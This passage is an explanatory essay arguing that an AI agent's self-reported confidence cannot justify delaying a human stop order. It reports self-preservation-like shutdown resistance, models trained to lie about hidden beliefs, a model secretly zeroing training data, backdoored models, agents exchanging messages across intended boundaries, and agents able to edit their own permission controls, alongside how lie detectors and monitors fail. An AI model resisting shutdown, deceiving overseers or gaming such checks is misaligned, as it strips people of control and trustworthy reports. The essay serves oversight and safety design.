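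A model can resist shutdown in a test for reasons other than a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined a Palisade Research test in which models had resisted shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared, from its written reasoning, to be trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. That is encouraging, although the instruction in Knecht's study was less effective.

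An agent's motive for reporting high confidence makes little difference to how well a gate works. An agent that wants to finish the migration gains as much from a high report as one that wants to survive, and developers train most agents to finish their tasks. The motive matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem, because a clearer instruction may correct a misunderstanding but is unlikely to correct a hidden goal.

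In all of these laboratory tests, researchers set up situations likely to produce interference, so the percentages don't predict how often a deployed agent would resist an operator. In the two studies of agents protecting one another, the agent that acted was often not the one at risk of shutdown. None of the tests had a confidence gate, so none measured whether a system raises its reported confidence to keep running.

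There is much less evidence on whether a system would know about a gate. Financial Express mentions research suggesting that some systems behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them, but this evidence is indirect. A coding agent that can read the software it runs in could presumably find the rule there, and the operator's confirmation prompt might also reveal it. A system trained with a gate doesn't need to know about it to report high confidence, because the rewards will already have favoured high reports.

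Models can report something that differs from what their own reasoning contains. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something. One of them assumes that the user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine forms. When the user asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it reasons that she is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denies it in its answer.

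Those models lie because researchers trained them to. Anthropic describes a case closer to ordinary work, in a simulated AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced some of the numbers that a training run needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly. Several other models also made unauthorized changes, but they disclosed them. This case can support either side. The model left a false impression until someone asked, but it then told the truth, and a gate involves asking the model.

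### Low belief in deceptive answers

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether deception shows up in the confidence that models report. For each answer a model gave, they asked it how likely the answer was to be factually correct, which they call belief, and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. If software just asks a model how confident it is, the reply could reflect belief, commitment or a mixture of both.

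The main tests used three open models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash). Some prompts told the model to give a false answer, while others put it under pressure, for example from conflicting incentives, without asking for anything false. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and flagged attempts to mislead. Human judges mostly agreed with the flags.

When the prompt asked for falsehoods, average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05, the lowest value on the scale, and 0.12, while commitment was much higher. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify. On a set of ethical dilemmas, this prompt raised Qwen's commitment to 0.85, from 0.44 under a prompt that only asked it to seem honest, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

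Deceptive answers also got lower belief when nobody had asked for deception. In the neutral condition, Qwen and GLM gave them between 0.22 and 0.49 less belief than their other answers, while commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. Using low belief as a warning sign, Asad and colleagues detected unprompted deception with an AUROC of up to 0.89. Qwen's figures on the two benchmarks were 0.88 and 0.86, and GLM's were 0.72 and 0.83. (They also report 0.99 for tests that include requested falsehoods, but some of that may come from differences between the prompts.)

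This is the best evidence that a confidence gate could work on a deceptive system. If a deceptive agent usually reports that its claim is probably false, its score stays below the threshold and the stop takes effect at once. The designer would have to ask about the agent's belief rather than its commitment, which is easy to do.

But in these tests the models lost nothing by admitting that a deceptive answer was probably false, because no decision depended on their belief reports. A gate makes the run depend on the report, which gives the model a reason to overstate its confidence, much as the mayor's decision gives the forecaster a reason to shade his forecast. The experiment shows that models can keep the two questions apart and often answer the one about belief accurately, but it doesn't show that they would do so if a low number ended the run.

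Asad and colleagues trained Qwen further on about 22,000 unethical answers to dilemmas. They used supervised fine-tuning, though they call it preference fine-tuning. The training examples didn't mention confidence. Among the answers flagged as deceptive both before and after this training, commitment rose by about 0.10 on each of the two pressure benchmarks, while belief hardly changed. On one benchmark, the share of these answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%.

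When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The answers may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that commitment itself made them persuasive. Still, an operator who reads a convincing explanation from the agent during a thirty-second delay might withdraw a justified stop command.

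The trained model could still recognise at least 95% of its own deceptive answers as deceptive, compared with 88% to 95% before training. Yet when it had to predict which of two answers it would give to a dilemma, it picked the deceptive one 48% of the time, up from 9% before training. So a model that can identify deception will not necessarily avoid it.

### When the false answer gets high belief

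Asad and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training that changes a model's behaviour when a particular detail appears in the prompt. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly when the detail was absent but often gave the wrong answer when it appeared. Six combinations of model and backdoor worked well enough to test, and they produced 877 false answers.

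Some of these models gave their false answers high belief, averaging 0.84 for one version of Gemma and 0.87 for one version of Qwen. For that version of Qwen, belief, commitment and token probabilities were all nearly useless for telling false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. A gate at 0.8 would often have treated false answers the same as true ones.

Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, the models weren't lying about their belief, and asking the question more carefully wouldn't help. But a model that was lying about both the answer and its belief would produce the same numbers, so no one can tell from the reports which is happening.

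### Lie detectors that read the model's internals

A designer might use a signal the system doesn't choose instead of relying on its reports. A lie detector is more relevant to the argument from scheming than a probe for task success, because it is meant to detect whether the model believes what it has just reported.

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared three lie detectors. The first is a probe that reads a model's activations while it answers. The second is a probe that reads them while the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. The researchers first tried the detectors on 31 open models whose prompts told them to lie about facts they knew. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models.

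They then tried them on the 13 models they had trained to hide something. The table gives median figures for both kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
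| Probe on the follow-up question | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

All three got much worse. The probe on the answer still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The signal had weakened, and the threshold for calling an answer a lie was also in the wrong place. The researchers had set that threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary answers. Thresholds are easy to get wrong even on prompted lies. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the threshold had been set. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of lies.

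The reasons for the decline differ by detector. When the researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to have caused its decline. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted version and may not generalize to this kind of secret.

A fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only the runs in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads reasoning. The result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a system that leaves its real aims out of its reasoning.

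Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can help as one tool among several, but well out of reach for them to support claims such as 95% certainty that a model doesn't hold a particular goal. A gate that delays stop commands at 95% confidence would need something close to that level of certainty. Suppose a designer is 80% sure that an agent is honest, and her detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, with equal rates of false alarms and missed lies. If the detector finds no lie, she should be about 88% sure, which is an improvement but far from enough to overrule an operator.

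It's unclear whether these figures understate or overstate how well detectors catch lies. Some of the trained models may not have held the hidden belief every time. If so, some answers counted as lies were not lies, and even a perfect detector would have been marked wrong on them. On the other hand, researchers must find out what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies that have already been exposed in some way. All 13 models also came from two closely related versions of Qwen.

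The researchers also did not train any model to get past the detectors. A developer who rewarded a system for passing a gate might do so unintentionally, because the reward would favour whatever raised the gate's reading, whether that reading came from the system's report or its activations. Internal signals are therefore harder for a system to choose than a reported number, but the incentives the gate creates can still affect them.

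### Mistakes and hidden aims that involve no lie

A perfect lie detector would catch an agent that estimates a 30% chance that its migration will succeed but reports 97%. It would pass an agent that really is 97% confident, even if that confidence comes from mistaking the live database for a test copy. It would also pass the robot with the sign error in its code, because the robot does expect carrying on to be better.

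A scheming system could sometimes pass a confidence check without lying. Suppose an agent plans to leave itself a hidden account in the new database. The plan works only if the migration succeeds, and the agent has good reason to be 97% sure that it will. If the check is based on how likely the migration is to succeed, the agent can pass by reporting its confidence honestly.

The designer could instead ask whether continuing is better for the operator than stopping. The scheming agent would then have to lie, and the detector would catch it. But the agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy would still sincerely answer yes. In the 10,000-run example, the gate delayed 64 justified stops. If the systems in those runs were all sincere, a perfect lie detector would clear them all, and the chance that a delayed run was good would still be 58%.

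## What it would take for a confidence signal to justify a delay

If delaying a justified stop does ten times as much harm as obeying a mistaken one, a delay pays only when the run is more than 91% likely to be good (the threshold L ÷ (L + V)). The gate in the 10,000-run example reaches 58%. A designer who wanted to replace its score with a better signal would have to show that the new one meets five conditions:

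1. It measures whether continuing is better than stopping.
2. It has proved accurate in runs that people ordered to stop.
3. It stays accurate under new conditions.
4. The system can't influence it.
5. The delay is short compared with the time in which harm can happen.

Whether continuing is better can depend on facts the agent never receives, such as the lawyer's phone call, so no signal can measure it for every stop order. A program can answer a narrower question, such as whether the database is halfway through a batch. If stopping there would split a customer's booking between two tables, it is better to work for two more seconds than to stop immediately. Engineers can check such a program by halting a test copy at hundreds of different moments. To check a signal of whether continuing is better overall, someone would have to learn everything the operator knew and then decide, for each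 stopped run, whether she had been right. Even then, two reviewers who put different values on lost data could disagree.

Nobody can test a confidence signal under unforeseen conditions. A designer could turn the gate off outside the tested conditions, but emergencies tend to involve something unfamiliar, so the gate would mostly be on when the operator had the least to worry about.

If a high score keeps the agent running, training can push up both its stated confidence and its internal signals. Even a separate program can depend on the agent. If it checks the migration by reading a log that the agent writes, it will miss any deletion that the agent mislabels. The program has to read the tables directly and run where the agent can't reach it. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) acknowledge that their own permission system, which blocks dangerous commands, runs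 on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with command-line access could edit the settings that switch it on.

A probe takes a fraction of a millisecond to run, but the delay lasts thirty seconds, and the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Designers can limit the harm by limiting the agent's speed. If the database limits the agent to 20 deletions a minute, the agent can delete about ten records during the delay. The software could also pause the agent while it computes the score or waits for the operator to confirm, but then the stop has already taken effect, and all that remains is to decide whether to resume.

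### Counting clean delays

To show that a signal is accurate in runs that people ordered to stop, a company needs enough of them. Suppose it tries out a gate and the first ten delays do no harm. That sounds reassuring but proves little. If a share ε of all delays is harmful, the chance of N harmless ones in a row is

(1 − ε)^N.

With N = 10, this is still 5% when ε is 25.9%. So ten clean delays can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that about one delay in four does harm. Taneja and Weber use this formula to work out how many clean approvals an agent should have before it may act without approval, and they criticise the common rule of ten. They warn that 25.9% isn't the chance that the next case will go wrong, which would be 1 in 12 if all failure rates were equally likely at the outset. Ten cases are a weak test because a gate that does harm in 10% of its delays would still get through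 all ten without harm about 35% of the time.

The number of clean cases a gate needs depends on L and V. A delay counts as harmful whenever the operator was right to order the stop. Delaying does more good than harm only if the share of delays that are harmful is below V ÷ (L + V).

| Harm of delaying a justified stop (L) | Harmful share must be below | Clean delays needed to show this at 95% confidence |
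|---|---|---|
| Equal to V | 50% | 5 |
| 10 times V | 9.1% | 32 |
| 99 times V | 1% | 299 |
| 999 times V | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A migration that saves its position after every batch belongs near the bottom of the table, because a mistaken stop loses so little.

A gate also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Even if only 0.1% of its delays are harmful, there is about a one-in-four chance that a test of 299 delays will include at least one harmful one. The company could allow for that with a larger test, which would need 473 delays to exclude a harmful share of 1% if one of them is harmful, and 628 if two are.

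The test plan has to be chosen beforehand. If the count restarts after each failure, any gate will pass eventually. A gate that does harm in exactly 1% of delays would produce 299 clean delays in a row after about 1,900 delays on average, 19 of them harmful. Taneja and Weber's system has this weakness because it resets the count after every rejection. By their figures, an agent that fails 5% of the time would get the required 59 clean approvals in a row after an average of 392 attempts.

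### Where the cases would come from

Suppose a signal is high on 90% of good runs and almost never high on bad ones. In the 10,000-run example, it would delay about 88 stop orders. At a hundred migrations a day, it would take about eleven months to accumulate 299 delays and more than nine years to accumulate 2,995, and by then the company would probably have replaced the agent.

The cases also have to be independent. If the company collects 300 clean delays over thirty nights, ten a night, each night's runs may share the same software, settings and kind of table, and so tend to go well or badly together. In the worst case the company has only thirty independent cases, which can rule out a harmful share above 9.5%, but not one above 1%. Copies of an agent can also affect one another directly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes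 an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

A bad confidence signal can go unnoticed when people make up for its errors. Taneja and Weber point out that when a person reviews every action, a clean record may be due to a good reviewer rather than a good agent. A gate has the same problem if operators who meet a delay find another way to halt the agent, as Yue did when she ran to her computer. The delay would be recorded as harmless, even though the operator prevented the harm.

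Testing the signal on live systems means delaying authorised stop orders hundreds of times before anyone has shown that this is safe. Testers could instead run the agent on a copy of the database, order stops at random, let it continue anyway and see what happens. But random stops would make the signal look more reliable than it is, because operators stop bad runs much more often than good ones. For more realistic stop orders, testers would have to plant faults and have real operators watch the log and stop the runs that worry them, but this would only cover faults the testers had thought of.

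A better method is to halt the live agent immediately whenever the operator orders a stop, and continue the run in a copy. The software copies the database and the agent's state, and the copy runs for thirty seconds where it can't affect anyone. Engineers then compare the two databases. This method uses real stop orders and real faults without delaying any of the orders.

The copy can't reproduce everything. Customers won't make bookings in it, and it won't include the lawyer's call, so someone still has to ask the operator why she stopped the run. An agent might also behave differently if it detected it was in a copy. Even so, a company considering a gate could collect this evidence without installing one.

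Homeland Security Newswire recommends a simpler exercise called a stand-down drill. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to its systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill also has to cover agents working as a team. It tests whether the stop works, which a company should establish before studying the benefits of delaying one.

### Whose confidence it would be

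A signal that met all five conditions would hardly be the system's own confidence any more. The best internal candidate is a probe that engineers fit to a model after its training is over, so that no later training can shape the activations to produce a favorable reading. People would trust the probe because its readings had been tested against hundreds of stopped runs that people had judged by other means, just as an engine's temperature sensor is tested against other thermometers. The probe would still miss any fact that the agent never received.

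Checks outside the agent can supply some of those facts. A separate program can compare record counts, read the server's address and confirm that a backup exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar rule for finished work. An agent's own report can mark a result as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark the job as complete. In trials that Jarmak cites, one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an outside test.

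Outside checks make mistakes too. A record count can be right while the contents are scrambled, and a second AI model can miss what the first one missed. Suppose a check passes 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones. After a stop order, a run that passes the check would be 85% likely to be good, compared with 58% for a run with high confidence. Both fall short of the 91% needed to justify a delay. A run that passed the check and also had high confidence would be 93% likely to be good, just enough to justify a delay, if the check's mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. But if the check were a second agent built on the same model, and it passed 80% of the bad runs in which the first agent was confident, the figure would be only 61%.

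So an outside check shouldn't delay a stop either, unless it has passed the same tests. It still has two advantages over the agent's confidence. Engineers can test a record count thoroughly because its rule doesn't change, and a bug in the count is unrelated to whether the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy. The operator is also an outside check, and in the example she errs in 1% of good runs and 20% of bad ones.

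### Stops that take time for other reasons

Some stops take time for reasons unrelated to confidence. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric explains that category 0 cuts power to the machine's moving parts immediately, while category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterwards. According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, designers may not use category 2 for stopping in the event of danger.

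For the migration agent, a category 0 stop would cut its database access at once, even in the middle of a batch. A category 1 stop would let a fixed program finish or undo the batch before cutting access, which might take two seconds longer. In a category 2 stop, the agent would finish the batch itself and keep its access while it waited for instructions, which is a poor way to stop an agent that may be doing damage. Engineers would choose the stop sequence beforehand, based on what a sudden halt would do to the database, and the sequence would be the same whether the agent was 5% or 99% confident.

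Better record-keeping can make even those two seconds unnecessary. If somebody halts the agent's software after the database has deleted some records but before the software has logged it, the log doesn't show whether the deletion happened. Jarmak describes a remedy in which the software logs each operation under its own number before carrying it out. After a stop, a replacement can resend the operation under the same number. If the deletion has already happened, the database can return the earlier result and do nothing further.

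Checking who sent a stop command can also delay it. A company has good reason not to let a stranger on the internet, or a sentence in a customer's email, halt its systems. Because the check depends on the sender rather than the agent's work, it can be accurate even when the agent is badly confused. But an operator might forget her password while the agent is deleting a database. It is safer to check her identity when she logs in at the start of her shift, so that she can later stop the agent with one click.

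Technical lag can be longer than any of these delays. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping the model jobs in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. That limit is five seconds longer than the delay in the database example, so it's fair to ask why anyone should object to the gate.

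Every job has an identification number, and the servers that run the models must confirm with Control Room that the number is still valid before they answer a request. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that, according to OpenAI, the lag comes from a caching layer the company uses to handle heavy traffic. A cache stores recent answers, so a server can presumably keep using a permission for some seconds after somebody withdraws it.

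The agent can do as much harm during those seconds as during any others. But the lag doesn't depend on how confident the model is, whereas a confidence gate would delay the stop in the runs where the agent is most confident, including those where it is confident because it has misread the situation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) also reports that OpenAI is working to reduce the lag to zero. Adding a thirty-second gate to the current lag would extend the wait to as much as 65 seconds.

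Control Room and a confidence gate also fail differently. If Control Room goes down, the servers refuse all requests and the models stop, whereas a gate whose score gets stuck at 97% delays every stop order.

To stop the migration agent's job, the operator would need both Control Room and a way to cut off access to the database. Control Room cuts off output from the model, but the rest of the job may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. If the agent had already started a script that deletes old tables, the script would carry on.

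The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* points out that no independent body has published a check of it. Clubic also describes a much longer delay in September, when OpenAI's staff received an alert about an agent in training within fifteen minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the run.

### What the safety standards allow

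ISO's emergency-stop standard rules out a confirmation prompt. Once somebody presses the button, the machine must stop its hazardous movements "without any further intervention". The standard also requires a design in which nobody has to consider the effects before pressing the button. It is up to the engineers to consider those effects in advance and make sure that a mistaken stop does little harm. They can provide a fixed shutdown sequence, and the stop must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

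Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but it doesn't set a time limit or mention confidence. A provider could argue that thirty more seconds of work are part of reaching a safe state. That would be convincing if the agent had to finish a batch, but much less so if the wait depended on its confidence score. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A prompt that shows them a 97% confidence score just as they order a stop would encourage that tendency.

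These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of high-risk system. Many agents will fall outside both texts. ISO's standard is for machinery, and a car-rental firm's database migration is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act.

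### Refusing, objecting and waiting

A system that disagrees with a stop order could refuse it, obey it and object, or delay it for a period people set in advance. We can compare these designs using the 152 stop orders in the 10,000-run example that were issued when the agent was highly confident. In 88 of them the run was good and the stop was mistaken, and in the other 64 the stop was justified.

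Suppose a mistaken stop costs £4,000 if it stands, and restarting a good run after a few minutes costs £400. A bad run costs £20,000 if it continues to the end, and letting it run for thirty more seconds costs £1,000. When the operator hears the agent's side, she changes her mind about 22 of the 88 mistaken stops and, wrongly, about 2 of the 64 justified ones.

| Design | Cost in 88 good runs | Cost in 64 bad runs | Total |
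|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, no objection | £352,000 | £0 | £352,000 |
| Refuse to stop | £0 | £1,280,000 | £1,280,000 |
| Stop at once and object | £272,800 | £40,000 | £312,800 |
| Delay thirty seconds and ask | £264,000 | £102,000 | £366,000 |

Refusing is by far the worst option, because every bad run continues to the end. It would be better than a plain stop only if a bad run cost less than £5,500.

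The best option is for the agent to stop and then send the operator its objection. It might tell her that it had copied and counted the batch before deleting the originals, that half the customers are now in the new tables, and that it can resume at batch 41. She can check each claim while the data stays unchanged. A thirty-second delay gives her the same information but less time to use it. Compared with objecting, the delay saves £8,800 in restarts but adds £62,000 in damage. It would cost less overall only if restarting a good run cost more than about £2,800. Some restarts do cost that much, as with the crane that has a beam half in place, but a controlled stop works there without any confidence score.

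The thirty-second limit at least caps the harm, and people choose it before anyone is under pressure. OpenAI uses a much longer limit for the alarms its monitoring raises during training and testing. It expects the teams responsible to pause an activity unless they can establish conclusively within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. Here the delay applies to a machine's alarm, and people judge whether the alarm is right.

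An agent that objects can also talk an operator out of a justified stop. In this example, objections are worth allowing only if they talk her out of fewer than four of the 64 justified stops. Asad and colleagues found that people were more inclined to follow the more committed of two deceptive answers, so a designer should leave the confidence figure out of the message and include only facts the operator can check. Because the agent halts regardless of what it reports, it has much less to gain from overstating its confidence than it would with a gate.

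### Confidence that can only add stops

A designer can still use a somewhat informative confidence score to add stops, as long as the score never cancels or delays one. The software can pause the agent when the score is low and ignore the score when the operator orders a stop.

In the 10,000-run example, operators miss 40 of the 200 bad runs. The agent's confidence is high in only 40% of bad runs, so a rule that pauses the agent whenever its confidence is not high would catch 24 of the 40 missed runs. It would also pause about 970 good runs that nobody had stopped. If catching a bad run saves £20,000, the rule saves £480,000 and is worth using as long as a false alarm costs less than about £495. A false alarm might cost £10 for a migration that can resume where it left off. If it cost £4,000, the false alarms would cost about eight times as much as the rule saved.

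If the score fails completely and the agent's confidence is high in every run, the rule never pauses anything, and operators miss 40 bad runs, as they would with no score. A gate using the same score would delay all 258 stop orders, including the 160 that were justified. If the score were always low instead, the rule would pause every run, which would be disruptive, but somebody would soon notice and fix it. A gate that delays a few justified stops, however, may go unnoticed for months.

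OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor, separate from the agent, that has this one-way power. It reads the whole record of a long session and can pause the work and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published how often false alerts have led Control Room to stop a job, so outsiders can't work out how much its mistakes disrupt work.

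False alarms may do the most damage by leading people to ignore alarms. Taneja and Weber argue that operators will eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every important action. When an agent installed 53 add-ons, their system held or blocked 170 commands, or 3.2 per add-on. If the operator had let ordinary commands through, the system would have held or blocked 0.5 per add-on, nearly all of them for running code straight from the internet. Most designers could make a similar cut by pausing the agent only before actions that are hard to undo.

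People may also watch less closely because they expect the software to catch problems. If this lowered the share of bad runs that operators catch from 80% to 70%, a working score would still reduce the number that go unnoticed from 40 to 24, but a score that was always high would raise it to 60. A company can measure this effect by planting faults in test runs and comparing how many its operators catch with the monitor on and off.
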